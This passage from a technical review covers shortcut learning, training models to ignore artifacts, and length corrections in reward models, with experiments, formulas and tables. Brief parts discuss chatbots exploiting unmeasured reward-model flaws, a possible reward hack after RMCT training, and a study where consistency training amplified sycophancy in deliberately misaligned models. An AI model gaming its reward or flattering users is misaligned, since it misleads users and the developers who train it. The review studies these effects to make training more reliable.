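Neutralising another shortcut removes a term from the sum, so the worst-case margin always rises and worst-case accuracy never falls. But if shortcut j was supporting the correct answer in a particular case, neutralising it lowers that case's margin M by s_j and makes the answer wrong exactly when 0 < M ≤ s_j. Full coverage is unnecessary, because the model is right in every case once s_c exceeds the sum of the remaining weights. The smallest set of shortcuts that must be neutralised to reach this point consists of the heaviest ones.

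The guarantee about the worst case does not extend to the number of errors or to average accuracy. In the example, neutralising length improves the worst margin from −2.5 to −1, but the answer is still wrong, and the number of failing cases rises from one to two. On a test where each shortcut misleads half the time, the original model would score about 69%. Neutralising length would reduce this to 50%, because position would outweigh the scan whenever they disagreed, whereas neutralising position would raise it to 88%. Developers who train away whichever artifact they happen to have measured may therefore lower accuracy by starting with the wrong one.

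Even the right choice lowers accuracy on questions like those used in training, where the shortcuts usually help. The original model would score about 97% on these questions and the repaired one 88%. The model misreads 12% of the scans, and the shortcuts had led it to the right answer on most of those.

A stronger core makes removing shortcuts less important. If the model read 99% of scans correctly, the core's weight would be 4.6, just enough to outweigh position and length together, and we would not need to remove any shortcut. Better knowledge of the subject would then be a general fix, which fits the finding by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues that stability rises with accuracy.

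That argument fails for training that fits noiseless data perfectly. In that case, gradient descent settles on the rule that separates the two answers by the widest margin, and a feature's contribution to the decision depends on how large it is in the input, not how reliable it is. Large shortcuts can therefore outweigh a core feature that is always right. In one of Alavi's examples, the core feature contributes 1 and the three shortcuts contribute 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49. When the last two shortcuts point to the wrong answer, the classifier is still right, by 1.81 to 1.13. After training neutralises the first shortcut, the classifier is wrong, by 1.13 to 1.

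In simulations of the logistic version where every training example was edited, the direction of change matched the theory in 99.4% of 19,200 cases, and 98.4% of the predicted losses occurred. When half the examples were edited, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred, because the shortcuts kept some of their weight. For example, a shortcut that is right 90% of the time normally has a weight of 2.2. Randomising it in half the examples makes it right 70% of the time, which reduces its weight to about 0.85.

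The theory also assumes that someone knows which feature is the core, which can't be determined from the training data. When two features that usually agree point to different answers, the right answer depends on which one is the core. A classifier that does well in those cases under one assumption does equally badly under the other. Option order is easy to rule out as the core, but the length or style of an answer may not be.

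### When a training edit changes the answer

When a training edit changes the correct answer and nobody notices, the example keeps its old label and teaches the model that the core is unreliable. A program that replaces "Hierarchy of needs" with "Ladder of necessities" comes close to making such an edit.

If a share δ of the edits reverse the core in this way, a core that was right with probability p now appears to be right with probability p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ, and its weight shrinks accordingly. Alavi shows that the model stays right in every case only while δ is below

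δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1), with σ(R) = 1 / (1 + e^(−R))

where R is the total weight of the remaining shortcuts. In the appendicitis example with position neutralised, p is 0.88 and R is 1.5, so δ* is about 8%. At that rate the core's weight has dropped from 2 to 1.5, and length can outvote the scan again. With both shortcuts neutralised, R is zero and the limit rises to 50%. Broader coverage therefore makes training more tolerant of bad edits.

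Error rates near 8% are realistic, since checkers found that about that share of the rewrites in the multi-format training by Liu, Zheng and colleagues were faulty. But in this model, a rewrite that only muddles a question does less harm than one that reverses its answer.

If the data are noiseless, so that the remaining shortcuts are right in every training example, one bad edit can produce a classifier that ignores the core completely, because only the shortcuts then agree with every label. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, a single bad edit reduced worst-case accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. With a penalty on large weights, the classifier tolerated up to five bad edits, or 30 with a stronger penalty. This extreme result depends on perfectly reliable shortcuts, since one genuine example in which a remaining shortcut is wrong would also restore some weight to the core.

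Automatic edits can also fail by changing too little. Alavi had an image-editing program change backgrounds and other context, while a second model checked that the main object was intact. In a trial on three sets of pictures, the program had altered the object in 39–81% of the edits that the checker accepted. Protecting the object's pixels almost eliminated this problem, but then only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed the kind of background. Edits that keep the same kind of background do little harm, but they also help little because the background still predicts the label.

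### Tests on photographs of birds

Alavi pasted photographs of birds onto scenes of land or water and stamped some of the pictures with a watermark reading "© PHOTOSTOCK". A network pretrained on ImageNet had to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The background matched the label in 95% of the training pictures, and the watermark matched it in 90%. The edits swapped backgrounds or switched watermarks on and off without changing the bird. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs.

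| Shortcut neutralised | Background misleads | Watermark misleads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
| Background | 99.5 | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| Watermark | 86.2 | 99.5 | 85.8 |
| Both | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.2 |

The theory predicts this pattern. Neutralising the watermark lowered performance by 5.7 points where the background misleads, and neutralising the background lowered it by 3.8 points where the watermark misleads, but the worst case improved at every step. Both losses are small compared with the 27-point gain in the worst case, so partial coverage was worthwhile here.

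The theory did not predict the size of the changes. In the measured averages, the bird outweighed both shortcuts combined, by about 4.7 to 3.5. By the voting rule, the ordinary network should therefore have been right in every case, but in the worst case it misclassified a third of the pictures. The averages don't show that the bird's vote is weak in pictures where it is small or unusual.

Alavi tested the effect of bad edits by replacing some birds with birds of the other kind and keeping the old label. With only the background neutralised, a 5% rate of such edits lowered worst-case accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, below the 66.5% of a network with no special training. With both shortcuts neutralised, the same rate lowered it by only 1.4 points.

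The predicted limits of 10% and 50% were still too high. Alavi attributes this to the shortage of waterbirds, which make up 21% of the pictures, and derives corrected limits of 3% and 21%. These fit the results well, but the correction was made after the original limits had failed, so it would have to be confirmed on another dataset.

A consistency loss made bad edits more harmful. With both shortcuts neutralised and 10% bad edits, worst-case accuracy was 85.9% with the loss and 96.9% without it. When a bad edit swaps a landbird for a waterbird, or the reverse, the loss trains the network to ignore the difference between them. With correct edits, the loss made little difference (98.2% with it, 98.0% without). Consistency losses for language models also added little beyond varied examples, so a developer who doubts the quality of the edits may do better without the loss.

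### Harder tests with four and eight shortcuts

In another experiment, Alavi trained small networks from scratch to tell cats from dogs. Each picture contained four artificial shortcuts (a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint pattern of stripes), and each shortcut matched the correct label 95% of the time. Using the animal alone, the networks could reach only about 73% accuracy, so every shortcut predicted the label better than the animal did.

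The networks did behave like weighted votes. The effects of reversing one shortcut at a time explained 99.6% of the variance in accuracy when several shortcuts misled together. Alavi then trained networks for all 16 combinations of neutralised shortcuts and measured how neutralising each additional shortcut changed accuracy in each case. Of the statistically significant changes, 97.6% went in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by 33 points on average where the newly neutralised shortcut had been supporting the right answer while another still misled.

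Worst-case accuracy averaged 0.0% with no shortcuts neutralised, 0.1% with one, 0.7% with two, 6.3% with three and 70.9% with all four. The underlying margin improved at every step, but a developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen almost no benefit from neutralising the first three. Neutralising all four also lowered accuracy on ordinary test pictures from 99% to 73%.

After every misleading shortcut had been neutralised, neutralising one more that supported the right answer lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on average, although the rule predicted no change. Most of that loss came when the last shortcut was neutralised, because some cats look like dogs and the network had been getting those right only through the shortcut. The rule doesn't allow for such cases because it assumes that the core always points to the right answer. Bad edits also lowered accuracy gradually in this experiment,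 whereas the formula implies a sharp limit.

Accuracy fell most in a version with eight shortcuts, of which training neutralised four. On pictures where only some of the other four were misleading, average accuracy fell 42.4 points, from 89.7% to 47.3%. It fell significantly for 11 of the 15 combinations of misleading shortcuts and rose for none. The remaining four combinations each had only one misleading shortcut, which the other three could still outweigh.

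Alavi concludes that training a network to ignore some shortcuts does not help it ignore others. That holds for the networks tested, but the experiment left little room for transfer because the shortcuts were independent of one another and the core feature was too weak to replace them. By contrast, training GPT-3.5 to ignore one kind of cue reduced the effect of several others, possibly because different cues act through shared parts of a model.

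### Lost support or greater reliance?

Li and colleagues describe the Whac-a-Mole effect as increased reliance on the remaining shortcut. In Alavi's logistic model, however, that shortcut's weight doesn't change. The model makes new errors only because the removed shortcut no longer offsets the remaining one when it is misleading. A developer can forecast errors from this loss by measuring the shortcuts before training, but can't forecast increased reliance this way.

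Both seem to happen in real networks. Lost support explains most of the significant declines in the four-shortcut experiment. But in one of its five runs, randomising the stripes shifted the ordinary network's output by only 0.08 on the log-odds scale. After training had neutralised the other three shortcuts, the same change shifted the output by 2.97. In the linear model, a shortcut's weight would have stayed near zero if it started there, so this network must have learned to use the stripes during the repair.

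An experiment on UrbanCars suggests the same. CutMix, a general augmentation that pastes a patch of one training picture into another, raised accuracy from 86% to 92% where only the object misleads, but lowered it from 82% to 52% where only the background does. Where both mislead, accuracy fell from 28% to 10%. The object gave no support to lose in that case, so the network must have come to rely more on the background. The theorem's worst-case guarantee doesn't cover CutMix, which isn't designed to neutralise any particular shortcut, and shouldn't be extended to augmentation in general.

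### Redundant shortcuts that flip tests miss

Flip tests that make one edit at a time can miss shortcuts that change the answer only when reversed together. Suppose the core feature has a weight of 1 and each of two shortcuts has a weight of 0.8. When all three agree, the margin is 2.6. Reversing either shortcut alone reduces it to 1, so the answer stays the same and both shortcuts look harmless. Reversing both reduces the margin to −0.6, which makes the answer wrong.

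In the eight-shortcut experiment, randomising any one shortcut changed at most 1.3% of the ordinary network's answers. A procedure that looked for shortcuts by measuring how often answers changed found none in three of five runs and stopped, although the network failed completely when all eight shortcuts pointed to the wrong answer. A second procedure measured how far each change moved the network's log-odds, whether or not the answer changed. It found all eight shortcuts in every run, and training on them raised worst-case accuracy from zero to 71%.

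If an edit preserves the correct answer, the model's error rate on edited inputs can't exceed its error rate on the originals plus the flip rate, which is the share of answers the edit changes. Low flip rates for individual edits guarantee little about those edits in combination. In one of Alavi's simulations, the model made 8.5% errors on ordinary inputs, and two edits changed 24.0% and 19.5% of its answers when applied separately. These three figures add up to 52%, but when both edits were applied together, the model got every answer wrong.

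Audits of language models that test each kind of edit separately, as Kamal and colleagues did, also miss shifts in probability that don't change the answer. If reordering the options lowers the probability of appendicitis from 0.99 to 0.80, the answer stays the same and no flip is counted, although the log-odds have fallen from 4.6 to 1.4. Testers who can read a model's probabilities should report such shifts as well as flips. When a company releases only the model's answers, testers can apply several edits at once to see whether their combined effect changes the answer.

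### A test on text

Alavi also trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such classifiers often predict that it does when the two sentences share most of their words. The HANS challenge set includes pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as "The nurse thanked the surgeon" and "The surgeon thanked the nurse".

A larger language model rewrote the training sentences in 12 ways, such as adding a negation, changing names or making a sentence longer. Training on all 12 raised accuracy on HANS from 59.0% to 64.7%. On the half of HANS where the second sentence does not follow from the first, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 31.7%. Some rewrites changed the overlap between sentences, but at most 2.1% of the accepted ones had the form that HANS tests, so the improvement extended beyond the exact training cases. Some of it could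 come from longer training, because the comparison doesn't include an ordinary model trained for the same number of extra steps. A method designed around the overlap shortcut reached 58.5% on the same half, so targeting the shortcut directly still worked much better.

Choosing which shortcuts to neutralise was harder in text than in images. A procedure that inferred them from the classifier's mistakes correctly identified the background and watermark in the bird photographs. In text, it confirmed mostly stylistic features, such as sentence complexity, and never word overlap or negation, the two shortcuts Alavi had expected it to find. Training on its choices did no better on HANS than training on all 12 rewrites. For language, using a wide variety of rewrites may therefore be safer than first trying to identify the shortcut the classifier relies on most.

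### Where language models depart from the theory

The theorems assume that shortcuts are independent and that a developer can change one at a time, but shortcuts in text often occur together. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a pair of sentences about temples in Nepal, where contrasting words like "all" and "neither" suggested a contradiction. One rewrite removed that shortcut and three related ones, including a negation in the second sentence, but the sentences still contradicted each other. This overlap can help, because training on one edit may neutralise several shortcuts at once.

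Removing one shortcut can also cause a real increase in the model's reliance on another. Suppose two shortcuts always agree in training and each has a weight of 1.5. If only the second misleads, they cancel out and the core decides. If an edit randomises only the first, the second becomes the sole source of the information they shared, and training can give it the full weight of 3. A core with a weight of 2 is then outweighed whenever the second shortcut misleads. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) lists how coexisting shortcuts influence one another as an open problem for language models, so there is little evidence on how often either outcome occurs.

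Many perturbations in audits weaken the core's vote or add noise rather than reverse a shortcut. A typo in "appendix" makes the core harder to read, and an unusual layout may confuse the model. Neutralising position or length does not restore the core's vote. The theory is most relevant to artifacts that predicted the answer in training, such as option position, answer length or a user's suggestion.

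The linear model also has only one task, in which a shortcut is never worth using. Language models perform many tasks, and a feature that is an artifact in one, such as order, can be essential in another. The theory therefore can't represent the over-invariance that results when a model learns to ignore such a feature in tasks that need it. Within the theory, only bad edits can make answers insensitive to the core.

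The theory also assumes that the model trains only on edited examples, but fine-tuning does not replace a language model's earlier training. If patterns learned earlier keep some influence, as in the half-edited simulations, both the repair and its side effects should be smaller than the theorems predict.

Finally, the theory assumes that a model's features are fixed and that training only changes their weights. This may be less of a problem for large pretrained models than for networks trained from scratch. When Alavi retrained only the final layer, the pretrained bird network reached a worst-case accuracy of 95.7%, compared with 19.0% for the cat-and-dog network, which had never learned to represent the animals well. If a language model already has features that represent what an inflamed appendix implies, training may only need to give them more weight. But pretraining alone doesn't remove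 shortcuts. Across six pretrained image networks of different sizes, worst-case accuracy on the birds after ordinary training ranged from 55% to 85%, and neutralising both shortcuts raised it to at least 97% in all six.

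## Reward-model studies: what happens when a corrected score is optimised

A reward model is a language model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to score new answers. Developers then train a chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Reward models also learn shortcuts from people's choices, such as a preference for long answers, and developers try to remove these shortcuts much as they remove artifacts elsewhere.

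Training a chatbot to maximise a corrected score is a harder test than removing a shortcut from a classifier. A bird classifier's test pictures stay the same whatever the classifier learns, but a chatbot in training changes its answers in whatever way raises the score, so it can start giving answers that score well only because of flaws nobody measured.

### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

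Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that Zheng and colleagues adapted to option order. The scores came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model, minus a penalty for length:

score = reward − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

They did four runs of 600 steps at each of three penalty strengths, λ = 0, 4 and 8. At λ = 8, cutting 50 tokens from an answer adds 4 points to its score. The table gives the averages. Its last row is the chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one, and 0.5 would mean that confidence carries no information about whether the answer is right.

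| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-ended accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Right answers more confident than wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The length penalty made answers shorter, as intended, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, held steady. But the chatbot got many more open-ended questions wrong and became slightly more confident. Training without the penalty produced neither of these two changes, so the penalty caused them. A developer who checked only answer length and MMLU would have considered the correction a success.

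Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias shifts the effect of training onto another. Their explanation is that reward models tend to score confident answers above hedged ones, and that a length penalty discourages hedging further because hedging takes words.

The evidence for lost accuracy is stronger than the evidence for a shift to confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, but 15 of those 19 points came from extra wrong answers and only four from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model favored confidence in the trained chatbot's answers, or whether the chatbot refused more questions. They used only one chatbot and one reward model, and with four runs at λ = 8, the error range for open-ended accuracy was wide, from 29% to 52%. Sycophancy, the other bias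 they measured, did not change significantly.

The side effect may also differ between set-ups. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Miao and colleagues in which a similar penalty left a different problem, over-cautious refusals. Miao and colleagues gave examples of these refusals but didn't compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty.

### Why an audit set can't separate success from failure

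Developers usually check a correction on an audit set, a fixed collection of prompts and answers. A typical correction estimates how strongly the score depends on length in that set and subtracts the estimate:

R′ = R − g · length

Here R is the original score and g is the estimated weight on length. By construction, the corrected score has no linear dependence on length in the audit set, so the check was bound to succeed.

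The correction takes effect elsewhere, on the answers that the chatbot produces after training. In the standard theory of this kind of training, the best chatbot gives an answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(R′(y) / β)

where π₀ is the starting chatbot and β controls how closely training holds the chatbot to its starting point. The result depends on which features go together in the starting chatbot's own answers. In the simplified setting that Lamparth and colleagues use for their proof, where the score is a weighted sum of features that follow bell curves, removing the weight on length changes the average of any other feature j by

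Δⱼ = −g · Cov(length, j) / β

Cov is the covariance between length and feature j in the starting chatbot's answers. It is positive if longer answers tend to have more of feature j, and negative if they tend to have less.

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by whether true quality rose and whether any other bias changed. If quality rises, the correction is a success when no other bias changes and a contaminated success when one does. If another bias changes and quality falls or stays the same, the result is substitution. If quality falls and no other bias changes, it is overcorrection. If neither changes, the correction had no meaningful effect. A further category covers corrections whose class depends on the audit set used to fit them, for example whether people or a language model labeled it.

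The table applies the formula to four imaginary chatbots. Accuracy stands for true quality, g and β are 1, and each covariance is 0.5, −0.5 or zero.

| In the starting chatbot, longer answers are | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| less accurate | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| less accurate and less confident | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| more accurate and less confident | +0.5 | −0.5 | Substitution |
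| more accurate | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The proof uses four starting chatbots like these, all with the same reward model, correction and audit set. Any score computed from the audit set must therefore be the same for all four, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in it. This means testers can't use ranking accuracy, the usual measure on reward-model benchmarks, to tell the outcomes apart. If length varies equally in all four chatbots, their answers also shorten by the same amount.

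The proof depends on the audit answers coming from a source other than the chatbot being trained, as is standard for these benchmarks. If the chatbot itself produced the answers, a tester could measure the covariances and, in this simple setting, predict the outcome.

The word "substitution" may also suggest the wrong mechanism, because the score's weight on confidence never changes in the formula. Confidence rises in the third row because the reward for length had been keeping it low, much as Alavi's classifiers failed after losing a shortcut they relied on. The classification also counts a change in another bias in either direction, so a correction that happened to reduce overconfidence would be classed as contaminated.

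### Testing published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues then tested two published length corrections on five reward models. For each prompt, a small Llama model generated 64 answers and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. This is a mild form of optimisation because it selects answers without training anything.

The first correction, by Huang and colleagues, fits a curve relating score to length across all prompts and subtracts it from the scores. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, it cut the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But selection compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The two results can differ because some prompts call for longer answers than others, and a curve fitted across prompts mixes those differences with differences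 between answers to the same prompt.

The effects on quality were small. In length-adjusted comparisons, the corrected reward model's picks won between 48.2% and 51.2% of the time against the uncorrected model's, doing significantly worse for two reward models and better for two. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points for one of them. The result shows that a correction can look good on pooled data and fail in use. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure other biases here, so we can't tell whether the correction moved the bias elsewhere.

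They also surveyed 30 works on correcting such biases and found that none reports enough evidence to establish success. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of those comes from the 64-answer test. Another twelve report better quality after optimisation but don't track other biases that might have changed. The remaining thirteen don't isolate the correction's effect on the optimised chatbot's quality. Most of these corrections may still work, because 25 of the 30 works are inconclusive.

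Lamparth and colleagues propose that developers optimise against the corrected reward model before declaring success, either by selecting the highest-scoring of many answers or through a short training run, using at least two different starting chatbots. Developers would then report changes in quality, length, confidence and sycophancy, along with the spread of the scores before and after correction. The spread matters because halving every score affects training in the same way as doubling β, even though it leaves all rankings unchanged.

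They prove that measuring quality and the other biases after optimisation is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly, because those quantities define the outcomes. In practice, developers have only proxies for true quality and an incomplete list of biases, so they can report at most that no measured bias got worse.

### Removing a bias from the internal representation

The second correction in the 64-answer test comes from Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, a paper with the same two lead researchers. It edits the numbers inside the reward model instead of the final score. To find a direction for length, they average the hidden states for long correct answers and for concise correct answers, then take the difference p, scaled to length 1. They then remove that direction from every new hidden state h:

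h′ = h − α(p·h)p

When α is 1, h′ has no component along p. For example, if p is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1), then p·h is 2 and h′ is (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to p.

Fein and colleagues measured how often five reward models scored a correct answer to a math problem above an incorrect one, both when the correct answer was concise and when it was verbose. The table gives the percentages before and after the edit.

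| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

DeBERTa seemed good at recognising verbose correct answers because it mostly chose the longer answer. Without the length direction, it did no better than guessing. The four newer models were trained on data that their developers had curated to remove the preference for length. On the same problems, the models penalised correct answers for being long, which looks like overcorrection.

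The edit also brought the penalty for hedging close to zero. Before the edit, putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer had lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average. Results were mixed for position bias. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four answer positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, but Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 7.6.

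Sycophancy persisted when Fein and colleagues tried to correct it. They added a user's suggested answer to each question and removed the direction that separated agreement from disagreement. Averaged over their four datasets, AllenAI-Llama-8B accepted wrong suggestions on 52% of the questions it could answer unaided, and the edit reduced this only to 50%. On questions it got wrong unaided, it accepted 82% of correct suggestions before the edit and 28% after. This is over-invariance, and it resembles what Gupta, Zhang and Jin found when they trained language models to ignore suggestions. Fein and colleagues also found that all five reward models favored or penalised the writing styles of particular language models. They argue that removing a single direction can't eliminate this bias because the bias has many sources that vary with the prompt.

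### Does the edit work on other kinds of text?

On RewardBench 2, a broad benchmark for reward models, removing the length direction lowered average accuracy only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues had set out to rule out a loss of five points. That threshold is generous, because about five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

The direction came from mathematics answers, but the edit also reduced the correlation between length and DeBERTa's scores on general text, from 0.61 to 0.07. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.44. Fein and colleagues interpret such increases as undoing an overcorrection. That makes sense for the mathematics problems, where the model had penalised length, but on RewardBench 2 its scores already rose with length before the edit. Whether the increase is an improvement depends on how much better the longer answers were.

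In the 64-answer test on AlpacaEval, the edit reduced the correlation between length and score within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04 and improved the chosen answers for four of the five reward models. The fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, had a win rate of 46.2%. Fein and colleagues derived new directions from AlpacaEval prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics, so the test shows transfer to new prompts of the same kind. On mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa.

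Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, went further and trained chatbots on the corrected scores. Their method finds the internal units whose activity tracks five surface features, including length, bold text and exclamation marks, and fixes those units at their median values. They compared it with a length penalty and Huang and colleagues' curve. With one of their two reward models, the length penalty cut a Gemma chatbot's answers from 1,538 characters to 1,194 but raised exclamation marks from 0.50 to 0.66 per answer. With the other, exclamation marks did not increase. The researchers' own method avoided the increase in exclamation marks, but this may be because it changed little, as it shortened answers by only 27 characters.

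Their results are also evidence against relying on audit sets. A 70-billion-parameter reward model had the highest overall scores on both reward benchmarks, but chatbots trained on its choices often did worse than those trained with much smaller, corrected reward models.

In theory, a reward model could ignore a bias completely. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a method can recover the features unrelated to a known bias if the data vary enough. If the bias is unknown, the proof requires several human raters who all respond to every genuine feature, and no bias can be common to all of them. Length bias may violate the second requirement, because many studies find that raters tend to prefer longer answers.

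### What carries over to option order and paraphrase

Training on reordered or reworded questions usually produces the model that people will use. No second model then searches for answers that exploit its remaining flaws, and the test questions don't change in response to the training. The flip rate directly measures that model's behaviour, whereas a reward model's dependence on length only helps predict how another model will behave. The losses under the length penalty are therefore weak evidence that training on option order would do similar harm.

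*reWordBench* (2025) trained reward models to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. The models also became more robust to other kinds of alteration, which suggests a more general repair. By contrast, Chua and colleagues' training on suggested answers did not help with paraphrased questions. A paraphrase changes many surface features at once, so paraphrases may work better for training than a single type of cue. But the *reWordBench* result concerns the reward model's scores before any chatbot is trained to optimise them.

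The separation is less clear when training itself uses a reward, as in Zheng and colleagues' work on option order and the RMCT method for resisting cues. A model can earn such rewards in unintended ways, and Gemma's new preference for option D after RMCT may be an example.

Even without a reward model, consistency training can also strengthen one fault while weakening another. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* applied it to models deliberately trained to misbehave. The training suppressed some faults, such as exploiting flaws in a reward, but amplified sycophancy. According to the paper, the outcome depends on which behaviours stay stable under the perturbations used in training. A model that flatters the user however the question is worded is already consistent, so the training does not push it to change.

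The argument about audit sets applies in full if a developer later uses the trained model to judge other models' answers. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama to choose between pairs of chatbot replies, and a developer could use those choices as rewards. Even if swapping the order of the replies rarely changed the model's choices on a fixed set of pairs, that result would be little help in predicting which replies a chatbot would learn to write for that judge.

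## Tests of what a trained model still responds to, and of what changed inside it

Most of the experiments so far measure how often harmless edits change a trained model's answers and how accurately it answers unedited questions. A model can do well on both measures by ignoring a whole class of edits.

Suppose a developer adds irrelevant sentences to the appendicitis question, such as a note about the patient's hobbies, and trains the model to keep its answer. The model might learn to work out which added sentences matter or to disregard them all. Either way, it keeps its answer when the hobbies appear and is equally accurate on the unedited question. The difference shows only when an addition matters, as in "That scan belongs to another patient. This patient's scan shows an inflamed gallbladder." The correct answer is now cholecystitis, but a model that disregards additions still answers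 "appendicitis".

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, describe a model by two rates:

S = P(answer stays the same | answer-preserving edit)

R = P(answer changes | answer-changing edit)

Every combination of S and R between 0 and 1 is provably possible. A model that always gives the same answer has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while a model that changes its answer after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1, so the average of the two rates is 0.5 for both. The proof uses an artificial model that handles the two types of edit by separate random rules. It therefore shows that a high S doesn't guarantee a high R, but not that the two are unrelated in real models. Because R counts any change of answer, a tester still has to check whether the new answer is right.

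### Image classifiers that missed real changes

The problem first drew attention in image classification. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a network that can run in reverse. They combined its final scores for one photograph with the rest of its internal numbers for another, then ran the network in reverse to produce a new picture. This picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet categories. A similar attack worked on a network with a standard design.

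These networks had only ordinary training, so over-invariance can exist before anyone trains for invariance. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute it partly to the cross-entropy loss, which encourages a network to use enough information to find the right label in the training data, but doesn't encourage it to use the rest.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested whether training for robustness makes the problem worse. Adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer when an image is changed in any way up to a certain size, but the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it alters what the image shows. Changing 20 well-chosen pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, while changing 20 scattered pixels leaves it a 3.

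For each MNIST digit the researchers used, a program found the most similar picture of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the original towards it, with a limit on the size of the change. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labeled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An edit counted as answer-changing if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. Between 21% and 55% of the computer-made edits met this threshold, depending on the limit. The table shows how often each network agreed with people's new labels. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

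| Network | Few pixels changed | Every pixel changed by up to 0.3 | Every pixel changed by up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, up to 0.3 per pixel | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, straight-line distance | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS (another type of defence) | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The undefended network missed many of the changes, but every defended network missed more. Some of the edits were larger than a particular defence was designed for, so not every figure shows a defence failing at its intended task.

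One network was mathematically proven to label at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On 100 computer-made edits of that size, it kept the original label 96 times. People had agreed on a new label for 37 of those pictures, so the network can have matched them on at most four of the 37. On the 50 edits made by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The proof is correct, but it rests on the assumption that no change within the limit alters the correct label, and many of these edits did alter it.

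The harm also extended to larger changes than the benefit did. Training against changes of up to 0.3 gave very little protection against changes of 0.4, but a network trained against changes of only 0.2 was worse than the undefended one at detecting real changes of 0.3 or more.

Tramèr and colleagues use an invented task to explain how such a network can still score well on ordinary digits. One feature, of size 0.5, defines the correct label. A second feature, of size 1, nearly always agrees with the first in the training data. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.99 can reverse the first but not the second, so training for robustness favors the second, which is only a shortcut. Randomizing the shortcut during training would remove this advantage. On MNIST, adding small shifts and rotations to the training made networks agree with people more often, but networks trained against large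 changes still did worse than the undefended network.

When the training allows large edits, part of this failure comes from edits that turn some pictures into a different digit but keep the old label. Reordering answer options hardly ever changes the correct answer, so the result might not apply there. A better test would train a model only on edits that are certain not to change the correct answer.

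### Edits with provable effects

Dong and Qin (2026) run such a test in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*. They use a mathematical problem in which a proof or a standard algorithm shows whether an edit changes the answer, so no human judgment is needed.

The problem is to find a graph's minimum spanning tree. A graph is a set of points joined by edges, like towns joined by roads, and here every road has a different cost. The minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of roads that connects all the towns. If A–B costs 2, B–C costs 3 and A–C costs 5, the tree uses A–B and B–C and omits A–C. In general, it omits a road exactly when the road is the most expensive on some loop.

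The model labels each road as in or out of the tree. Dong and Qin use three types of edit, applied here to the small map. The first two types attach a pair of new towns, D and E, to the map, with a road of weight 1 between them.

| Edit | Change to the map | Effect on the original roads |
|---|---|---|
| One-road attachment | C–D, costing 4, connects the new towns | None |
| Two-road attachment | B–D, costing 0.5, and C–E, costing 0.7, connect them | B–C drops out |
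| Cost change | A–C falls from 5 to 1, with no new towns | A–C comes in and B–C drops out |

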